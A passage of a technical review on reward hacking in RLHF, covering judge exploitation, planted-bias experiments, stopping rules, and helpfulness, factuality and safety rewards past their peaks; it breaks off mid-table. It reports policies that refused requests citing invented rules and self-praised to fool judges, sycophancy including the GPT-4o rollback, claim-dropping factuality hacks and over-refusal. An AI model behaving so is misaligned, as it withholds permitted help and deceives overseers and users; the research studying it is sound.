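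With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it refused users' requests, justified the refusals with an invented rule, and added text claiming that its answer was good. All 100 responses they inspected used this strategy. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to cover this strategy, but the judge still gave the responses high scores.

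The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It preferred the policy's answers about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The benchmark differs from the training in its judge, its prompts and its use of pairwise comparisons. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86% on them with a similar strategy.

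For a developer looking for a proxy point, this is worse than a late peak, because the gold score never peaks even though the answers have become useless. The sudden rise after a long period of slow progress was a warning, and reading a few dozen outputs would have confirmed the problem.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict which curve would follow. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

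| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |

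The gold score kept rising only when the training judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the two judges then had the same weaknesses, so whatever deceived one deceived the other. A developer who trains a reward model on a large language model's outputs should therefore not use that same model as the held-out judge. A judge that is independent of the training process can still be deceived, as GPT-4.1 was. Of the three base models, Llama-3.1-8B produced the policies with the strongest effect on Arena-Hard.

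### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody knows which biases a judge has or when the policy began to exploit them, so it is hard to check whether a yardstick is working. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which both are known. A clean judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds one planted feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the clean judge's score excludes the bonus but still contains any bias the model already had.

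They planted four biases, one at a time:

- lexical, for certain words or phrases
- tone, for blessings and similar friendly closing remarks
- self-praise, for statements that the answer is good
- format, for a particular structure

Each bias was tested on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because such features are rare in those tasks.

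#### When hacking starts

The onset of hacking is the first step at which two smoothed measures both reach their thresholds. One is the average gap between the training score and the clean score, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The other is the share of top-scoring responses that contain the planted feature, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each pair of thresholds gives one candidate onset, so each run has 12. The most common candidate becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest mark the ends of a window around it.

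| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Window | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful response contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. On both datasets, hacking began later for features with lower ratios. A feature that tends to accompany good answers gets reinforced along with them, while one that tends to accompany bad answers can spread only through its bonus. With six runs, the pattern is only suggestive, though the order stayed the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

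The format bias has by far the widest window, at 142 steps. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format spread slowly because the policy had difficulty producing it. A slow change has no clear starting point, so the choice of threshold determines whether a developer dates the problem to step 301 or step 443.

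The onset also differs from the proxy point. The bonus is either 0 or 0.5, so the average gap is half the share of responses that earn it, and a gap of 0.08 means that 16% do. Neither threshold depends on whether the clean score has fallen. In the six runs the clean score levelled off or declined as hacking spread, but a developer still has to use the clean curve to find the peak.

#### A benchmark that missed the damage

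The finished policies also took tests they had not trained on. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers. After training on VerInstruct, the scores were:

| Training reward | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 |
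| Format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself scored worst on IFBench, almost ten points below the policy trained without a planted bias, but best on Arena-Hard. Among the policies trained on HealthBench, those with lexical and tone biases scored three to four points lower on HealthBench than the one without a bias, but about the same on Arena-Hard (10.5 and 10.7, against 10.6). Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the learned habits happen to suit Arena-Hard's judge. The small differences on Arena-Hard may also be noise. In either case, a developer who used Arena-Hard as the yardstick would have missed most of the damage.

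#### Finding the onset from training logs

The same runs tested whether a language-model agent can find the onset without access to the clean score. The agent could read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from every stage of training and run its own calculations. In successful cases, it compared early and late responses, guessed what the policy had learned to exploit, measured how common that feature was at different steps, and narrowed the search to the steps where it spread.

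The best version missed the reference windows by a total of 11 steps over the six runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed them by 80 steps when it used the same underlying model, and by 224 when it used Claude Opus. Simple monitors that examined a few responses at each of 16 steps raised no alarm in three of the runs. The specialised agent cost about five cents a run.

The agent was better at finding when the change happened than what caused it. One version placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench one step from the reference but called it a formatting template. The comparison also included only runs in which the policy had learned the planted feature, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The features were easy to see in the text, whereas a policy that became subtly less accurate would leave fewer traces in its logs. For finding a proxy point, the agent's most useful result is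 the step it identifies, because a developer can look more closely there and collect human labels.

### Stopping when the yardstick falls

A developer with a held-out score still needs a rule for deciding that it has peaked. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*EvalStop*, 2026) propose stopping a run after the score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. They intended the rule for cloud platforms, where stopping a run early frees its processors for other customers.

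EvalStop was tested only in simulation, with quality curves generated by formulas and no models trained. In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs were RLHF runs. The simulator made quality peak between 55% and 75% of the way through 60% of these runs and then decline, while in the rest it improved until the end. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the declining runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were declining. A rule based on the training loss caught only 38.3%, because the loss levels off whether or not quality declines.

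Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.5% for EvalStop and describe it as one in seventy healthy RLHF runs. The true rate for those runs is probably higher. A rival rule that stops every RLHF run has a reported false-positive rate of only 64.5%, so the calculation must also count other kinds of job that the rule never stops. EvalStop's rate among healthy RLHF runs alone would then be about 2.3%.

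The results depend on how noisy the held-out score is. EvalStop caught 89% of the declining runs when the score's standard deviation at each checkpoint was 0.05, and 70% when it was 0.12. If the score were a win rate from human comparisons, these standard deviations would correspond to about 100 and about 17 comparisons per checkpoint. Both are far fewer than the 1,570 calculated above, because the simulated quality falls by 10 to 30 points after the peak, and detecting a decline that large takes far fewer comparisons than locating the peak.

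Waiting for two declines also takes time. The rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computation when evaluations came after every 15% of the run, compared with 24.1% when they came after every 5%. A developer who wants a threshold can use the proxy score at the best saved checkpoint, but evaluations 15% apart give only a rough estimate.

Quality sometimes levels off in real runs, but never in the simulation. On a flat stretch with independent noise, any three consecutive scores are in falling order one time in six. Over seven evaluations, the chance of at least one such sequence is about 60%, so the rule would stop most of these runs, though stopping them would lose little quality. More importantly, the simulated score is true quality plus random noise, with no bias that grows during training. The policies that deceived gpt-oss-120b would have passed this test at every checkpoint.

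### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Human labels can remove a judge's bias. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set of comparisons, and people label a small random sample of them. The developer uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall result.

Suppose a judge gives a checkpoint a win rate of 62% over 10,000 comparisons. On a random 500 of these, the win rate is 63% according to the judge and 55% according to human raters. The judge therefore overestimates the win rate by about 8 points, and the corrected figure is 54%. This correction works whatever the cause of the bias, as long as the sample is drawn at random from that checkpoint's comparisons.

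The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the small sample, and it depends on how often the judge and the raters disagree about individual comparisons. If they disagreed on none, a handful of labels would do. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the raters', subtracting its error would only add noise. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. With ρ for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, it needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as human ratings alone. The following figures assume win rates near 50% and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts:

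| Agreement between judge and rater | Labels needed, simple version | Labels needed, weighted version | For a 5-point difference, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120% | 84% | about 1,320 |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | about 1,000 |
| 90% | 40% | 36% | about 570 |

Below 75% agreement, the simple version needs more labels than using no judge at all.

Disagreement among raters limits how many labels a judge can save. Coste and colleagues put that disagreement at about 25% of comparisons. At that rate, even a judge that knew exactly what share of raters would prefer each response would have a ρ² of only 0.5 with a single rater's label, so it could save no more than half of the labels. The 2-point difference that took 9,800 comparisons per checkpoint would still take at least 4,900.

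The saving is also likely to shrink as the policy moves past the peak, which is when the developer needs it. The policy then produces more of the responses that automatic scores misjudge, and a held-out judge that shares some of these errors will agree with people less often. The developer has to measure the judge's bias on a separate sample from each checkpoint. A single correction would work only if the bias were constant, and a constant bias wouldn't need correcting because it doesn't move the peak of the judge's curve.

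### When the raters are wrong too

The corrected score is an estimate of what human raters would say, and raters have biases too. The survey by Wang and colleagues traces part of reward hacking to these biases. In their account, raters regularly approved of features such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting when the preference data were collected. The reward model then learned to score these features highly, and the policy learned to produce them. This explanation doesn't measure how often raters go wrong. But if a reward model's errors came from its raters, new raters of the same kind will tend to repeat them, so their ratings fail the condition that a held-out judge has to meet.

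People can recognise these features reliably when they know what to look for. To check the onset windows in CHERRL, Wang, Hao and colleagues had five annotators read 120 responses from before, during and after the onset, without knowing which was which, and mark the planted feature as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 of the responses, and at least four agreed on 101. However, the annotators were co-authors of the paper, had practised on examples, and were given a description of the feature with each response. An ordinary rater, asked only which of two answers is better, has none of these advantages.

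## How do helpfulness, factuality and safety rewards go wrong past their peaks?

Optimising a helpfulness reward for too long leads to padded or overly agreeable answers. With a factuality reward, the policy drifts towards true statements that don't answer the question. A safety reward soon nears its maximum, and the policy starts refusing harmless requests, a harm that the safety score does not measure. Two of the studies below recorded the training step at which a helpfulness reward stopped improving the answers. None of the studies measured a proxy point, in units of the reward, for any of the three components.

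### Helpfulness: length

People tend to choose the longer of two answers, and helpfulness reward models learn that preference. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Sungdong Kim and Minjoon Seo tested the effect of rewarding length alone by replacing the reward model with a formula. The simplest version was the number of words in the answer divided by 100. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they scored its answers to 805 prompts, using the open reward model StarlingRM-34B as the gold model.

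On both datasets Kim and Seo used, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run. An earlier study had found length alone to be an effective reward, but its runs lasted at most 400 steps, so they probably ended before the decline. Kim and Seo standardised the scores before plotting them, so their curves show the step at which quality peaked but not the number of words at that point.

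They then multiplied the length reward by a repetition penalty, which is the share of three-word sequences that occur only once, and by a measure of relevance to the question. The final version kept this product for open-ended questions. For closed-ended questions, it dropped length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead. The table shows the results on one dataset. The rank correlation compares the proxy and gold scores across checkpoints, and a value of 1 means they always rose together.

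| Training reward | Rank correlation with gold score | Tokens per answer | Sentences on topic | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 126 | 85.9% | 15.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5% | 16.9% |
| Length, repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| Length, repetition, relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% | 23.2% |
| Different reward for each question type | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1% | 23.4% |

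The policy trained on length alone wrote almost three times as much as the initial one, and nearly a quarter of its sentences were off topic. It still scored 67.5 on Vicuna-Bench, where GPT-4 compares answers, against 50 for the initial policy. The damage was clear on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of conventional language tasks. On the other dataset, rewarding length alone cut the score on these tasks from 34.9 to 7.4.

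An open-ended question such as "How can I make a good first impression?" usually benefits from a longer answer, provided it stays on topic, but a closed-ended question such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" does not. Rewarding length for both types produced a lower gold score on closed-ended questions than using a separate reward for each type did. It also reduced the Super-NaturalInstructions score from 34.9 to 22.6, while the separate rewards left that score unchanged. A single threshold on average length would therefore be too low for open-ended questions or too high for closed-ended ones. Kim and Seo compared finished policies, so they did not locate a separate peak for each type.

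The separate rewards also eventually stopped improving the gold score, but they did not make it fall. When Kim and Seo extended training to 10,000 steps with other initial policies, the score levelled off after about 5,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter policy and about 2,000 for a 13-billion-parameter one.

### Helpfulness: flattery and confident tone

Some developers add a reward based on the reactions of ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji. They used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The reward for all three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on the heart prediction was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

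In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The average helpfulness score fell as the weight increased, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. The policy also learned to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they close a conversation, which probably taught the reward model to associate farewells with hearts.

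The proxy point in this experiment depends on which measure is used as the gold score. The rate of hearts from real users was still rising at the highest weight tested, but the helpfulness score had already fallen at a weight of 0.1. Before anyone trained on it, the heart reward model had looked very reliable, because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues still advise against using it without other checks, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

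#### The GPT-4o rollback

User feedback also helped make GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model. The updated version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

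OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and added sycophancy tests to its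 release process.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because the test's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate agreement highly, both the training signal and the test results improve as the model becomes more agreeable. The company's account is an early assessment of an update that also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It includes no reward scores or training curves, so it doesn't show how far training had gone when the answers began to get worse.

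#### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a policy more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They studied the idealised policy that reweights the initial responses by exp(λ × reward), with a larger λ for stronger optimisation. Suppose a share p of the initial responses to a prompt agree with the false belief and the rest correct it. The share that agree then changes by

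p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

where each M is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the responses named. When λ is small, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When λ is large, a few responses with extreme rewards can decide it.

In an invented example, half of the initial responses correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of these score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 3.

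| λ | Average reward | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 45% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.64 | 85% |

If quality means correcting the user, the proxy point is 1.00. A developer who compared average rewards before training would not have expected a problem, because corrections receive an average reward of 1 and agreement receives only 0.3.

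Because of the factor p(1 − p), weak optimisation adds little sycophancy to a policy that rarely endorses false beliefs. The factor is 0.25 when half the initial responses agree and about 0.01 when 1% do. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to raters who prefer agreement. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreement and correction were common and shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration tested. They derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its initial level. They did not set out to measure a proxy point.

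There is less evidence on confident tone. Kim and Seo cite earlier findings that assertive wording can bias human ratings. It is plausible that confidence increases past the peak, but none of the studies discussed here tracked it against a helpfulness score during training.

### Factuality: precise answers to the wrong question

A factuality reward for long answers usually measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. VeriScore, a common tool for this, uses a language model to split the answer into separate claims and checks each one against web search results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made it fast enough for reinforcement learning, cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. Their precision reward is

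F / (T + 1)

where F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims.

This formula rewards leaving claims out. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73. Cutting it to ten claims that are all supported raises the score to 0.91, even though the reader gets 20 fewer supported claims. Adding 40 more correct claims to those ten would raise the score only to 0.98, and each addition risks an error. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies of factuality training often ended up with shorter, less detailed answers.

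A policy can also raise its precision by changing the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

They therefore tested two further rewards. One is a bonus for detail that grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. The other is a relevance reward, which is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to the initial model's and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several combinations of rewards and averaged the results over six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to measure the win rate against the initial model.

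| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail (0.01), relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail (0.1), relevance | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone did not reduce the number of supported claims here, but GPT-4o usually preferred the initial model's answers. Adding the detail bonus improved both factuality measures further but produced the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less pertinent. A developer who tracked only precision and the number of supported claims would have missed the problem.

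The relevance reward raised the win rate by 11 points over the precision reward alone, with almost the same precision (68.1% against 69.7%), so a threshold on precision would hardly distinguish the two policies.

The table shows finished policies, each trained for one pass through about 4,000 prompts. It doesn't show whether the precision-only run improved before it got worse, so it can't be used to find a proxy point for precision. The evaluation also used the original VeriScore, which may share errors with the faster version used in training. The win rate is more independent, but it also comes from a language model. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

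Answers can become too short or too long. Chen and colleagues added a bonus for detail, while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality rewards with a penalty for excessive length. It also adds a general preference reward model to keep the answers readable.

### Safety: refusing harmless requests

A safety reward scores how harmless an answer is. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, calculate it as 1 minus the highest harm score that a moderation classifier gives the answer in any category. A polite refusal contains nothing harmful, so it scores close to 1 whatever the request was. This is true even for a harmless request such as "How to kill the lights", which *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of the kind of prompt that provokes false refusals.

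When Kim and Kumar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the safety of its answers to harmful prompts levelled off early in the run. After that, a developer could learn little from the safety score about further changes in the policy. In some versions of the training, helpfulness on harmless prompts declined.

That decline is weak evidence against the safety reward itself, because Kim and Kumar also rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning before it gave a safe answer. They did this to help it distinguish harmful requests from ambiguous ones. The harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts, and they blame this for the loss of helpfulness. Helpfulness held up when they applied one reward to the reasoning and the other to the answer.

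Supervised fine-tuning on refusals provides more direct evidence of over-refusal, although it uses no reward model. After safety training in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of attacks but refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The paper's explanation is that a training update on a toxic prompt also affects the model's response to similar prompts, and harmless prompts that look toxic are very similar to toxic ones.

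*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless parts of the harmful training prompts. "Inject", "drop" and "execute" occur in both attacks and ordinary database work, and a model can learn to refuse whenever they appear. Adding general harmless examples to the training data still left strong over-refusal, but adding harmless examples built around the same trigger words reduced it considerably.

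#### How many refusals is one violation worth?

Xu and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off for several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their method, CGPO, is a form of constrained training in which separate judges mark each response as acceptable or not. They tried it with three optimisers: CRPG, CRRAFT and CODPO. DPO is a simpler method that learns directly from preference pairs without a reward model.

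| Training | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3% | 18% |
| DPO | 2% | 17% |
| PPO | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO with CRPG | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO with CODPO | 1% | 24% |

The policy with the fewest unsafe answers refused the most harmless prompts, and the one with the most unsafe answers refused the fewest. But a safety score alone doesn't determine how often a policy refuses. The DPO and CRRAFT policies ended with the same rate of unsafe answers, but DPO refused 17% of harmless prompts and CRRAFT refused 12%.

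To locate a proxy point for safety, a developer has to decide how to combine the two rates into a gold score. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally common and an unsafe answer is as bad as a false refusal, CRPG is the best of the six. If an unsafe answer is ten times as bad, CRRAFT is best, and if it is twenty times as bad, CODPO is best. The more weight the developer gives to unsafe answers, the further the safety reward can rise before the gold score peaks.

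These are again finished policies. None of the studies discussed here plots a learned safety reward against false refusals during a reinforcement-learning run, so none measures the score at which a safety reward stops tracking true quality.

Over-refusal can also come from outside the safety component. Xu and colleagues report that a reward model can mistakenly give high scores to refusals of harmless chat prompts, and they added a judge to catch these. User feedback has the opposite bias. Han and colleagues found that their heart reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract this bias.

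### Why one stopping point does not suit every task

Xu and colleagues consider it impractical to stop training at the same point for every task, because each reward model has its own flaws. They take this reason partly from Moskovitz and colleagues, and their own experiments illustrate it. The table compares a lightly tuned starting model with the same model after 600 steps of PPO.

| Benchmark | Before PPO | After PPO |
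|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 (chat) | 13.3 | 24.8 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult chat prompts) | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| MBPP (coding), four worked examples in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| MBPP, no examples | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| HumanEval (coding), four worked examples | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 0.15 | 0.006 |

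The policy improved at chat, instruction following and mathematics, but its coding performance collapsed when the prompt contained no examples. It still coded well when given examples, which suggests that it could still program but had stopped presenting its code in a form the tests accepted.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues ran CGPO with the CRPG optimiser twice, once with its judges and once without. Without the judges, coding scores on prompts with no examples dropped markedly after 180 steps, while mathematics scores still improved over the run as a whole. Stopping at step 180 would have protected the coding scores but given up any later gains in mathematics. With the judges, which tested the code by running it, the same coding scores did not collapse and finished at 0.63 on MBPP and 0.76 on HumanEval. The peak at step 180 therefore came from the reward, not from a limit on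 how well the model could learn to code.

The right stopping point also depends on the starting model. When Xu and colleagues started from a model with extensive DPO training, its helpfulness, mathematics and coding with examples declined markedly late in the run. A model with only a little DPO training finished better under the same method, although it had started behind.

Zhang and colleagues propose stopping each training run separately, but this doesn't solve the problem when one run covers several tasks, because the tasks share a policy. Xu and colleagues separate the prompts by task and give each task its own judges and training settings, including a limit on KL divergence.

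Setting a threshold for each component doesn't automatically separate different kinds of prompt. Xu and colleagues use a single helpfulness reward model for chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Its average score could reach a threshold because chat answers got longer, even if the code no longer ran. A developer would therefore need to measure the score, and look for its peak, separately for each kind of prompt.

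## How much does a misplaced threshold cost?

Constrained training holds a score at whatever threshold the developer supplies, so an error in the threshold carries over into the finished policy. Near a smooth peak, a small error should reduce quality very little. On the invented surface introduced earlier for two reward models, setting both thresholds 10% too high lowers the gold score by 1%. But when Moskovitz and colleagues raised or lowered both thresholds by 10% in their DailyDialog experiment, the final evaluation score was visibly lower in both cases. A 10% change was a much larger error there than it sounds, and the policy probably could not reach the higher thresholds.

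### The constrained problem

Write vᵢ for the policy's average score on component i and θᵢ for its threshold. ξ-PPO solves

minimise KL divergence from the initial policy, subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every i

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraints in one expression. For two components it is

L = −KL + ξ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + ξ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the Lagrange multipliers. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. The multiplier update is

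ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

with a step size η. The multiplier grows while the score is short of its threshold and shrinks, if necessary below zero, once the score overshoots.

Noise in the scores makes these updates unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier through a tanh function, which gives a weight mᵢ between −1 and 1. PPO then trains on

(2 − m₁ − m₂) × A_KL + m₁ × A₁ + m₂ × A₂

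Each A is an advantage, which measures how much better than expected the policy did on that reward. A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the initial policy. The weight on KL shrinks as the multipliers grow and reaches zero when both are at their maximum. For "at least" or "at most" constraints, a sigmoid keeps the weights between 0 and 1.

Moskovitz and colleagues also made two smaller changes that helped. They used almost no momentum in the multiplier updates, because momentum kept a multiplier high long after the policy had met its constraint. They also measured violations from the rewards the policy earned, because the usual value estimates are inaccurate early in training and can make a violated constraint look satisfied.

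### Which objective works best

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways of using the component scores.

| Method | What training aims for | Constraint on each score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High weighted sum of scores, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Small squared distance from the thresholds | None |
| μ-PPO | Low KL divergence | At or above its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Low KL divergence | Exactly at its threshold |
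| All-PPO | High weighted sum of scores | At or below its threshold |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores over five seeds, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The differences are modest, since the plotted scores for all five methods lie between roughly 0.58 and 0.70. PPO and PPO-SAT used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs each.

The three constrained methods roughly met their constraints. Scores under ξ-PPO settled close to both thresholds, and scores under All-PPO stayed below them. Under μ-PPO, both scores reached their thresholds, but the intent score kept rising, which may explain why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. μ-PPO stops rewarding a score once it passes its threshold but doesn't push it back down, so training on METEOR can also raise the intent score. A threshold that is too low therefore does less harm under μ-PPO than under ξ-PPO, but a correct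 threshold also gives less protection.

PPO-SAT may have done worse for a reason unrelated to its goal. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest a penalty of (score − threshold)² for it. A single reply's intent score is either 0 or 1, and the threshold is 0.48, so a reply with the right intent is penalised by 0.52² ≈ 0.27 and one with the wrong intent by 0.48² ≈ 0.23. If the penalty is applied to each reply separately, it is smallest when every reply has the wrong intent. Penalising the distance of the *average* score from 0.48 would avoid the problem, but the paper does not specify which version the code used.

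The constrained methods also adjust their weights throughout training, so the weights do not depend on a planned stopping time. To test this, Moskovitz and colleagues trained PPO and ξ-PPO for 384,000 steps with settings they had tuned for 128,000. ξ-PPO was more stable, but the comparison used only three seeds, and a 2025 retest of the general claim gave a less favourable result.

### Moving the thresholds by 10%

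To check whether the proxy points were good thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues reran ξ-PPO with both thresholds 10% lower and again with both 10% higher.

| Thresholds | METEOR | Intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 0.207 | 0.432 | Faster early gains, then a lower plateau |
| Proxy points | 0.23 | 0.48 | Highest final score |
| 10% higher | 0.253 | 0.528 | Lower final score |

The low thresholds produce quick early gains because they are easier to reach, so the policy can start reducing its KL divergence sooner. But ξ-PPO then holds the scores at a level where raising them would still improve the replies. With the high thresholds, the KL objective had no effect on the policy, which pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

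The paper shows these results only as curves, on a scale from about 0.50 to 0.70, so the losses are hard to state precisely. The test also covers only three settings. The proxy points did better than thresholds 10% higher or lower, but a pair 3% or 5% away might do as well or better. Because both thresholds moved together, the test doesn't show which of the two errors did more damage.

Thresholds from the single-reward sweeps also did worse than the joint proxy points. On the invented surface, using single-reward thresholds loses a quarter of the gold score, though the real loss may be quite different.

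### The price of a threshold and the loss from missing it

A misplaced threshold changes both how far the policy must move from the initial one and the quality of the answers. The Lagrange multiplier measures only the first effect, in terms of KL divergence.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty rate for constraint violation. In ξ-PPO, its unit is nats per point of score. If the policy meets its thresholds with the smallest possible KL divergence, raising threshold i by a small amount Δ adds about ξᵢ × Δ nats to that divergence. With a multiplier of 3, for example, raising the threshold by 0.01 adds about 0.03 nats.

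The gold score, by contrast, has zero slope in every direction at its peak, so a small error in a threshold has no first-order effect, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The invented surface, G = x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2, peaks at x = y = 2/3. Setting both thresholds too high or both too low by a fraction ε gives G = (2/3)(1 − ε²), so an error of 10% lowers the gold score by 1%, and an error of 50% lowers it by 25%.

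To compare the two effects, suppose that under the initial policy the two component scores are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution for every prompt. Raising the average of one score to θ then requires a KL divergence of at least θ²/2 nats from the initial policy, and the corresponding multiplier is θ.

| Both thresholds | KL (nats) | Each multiplier | Gold score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
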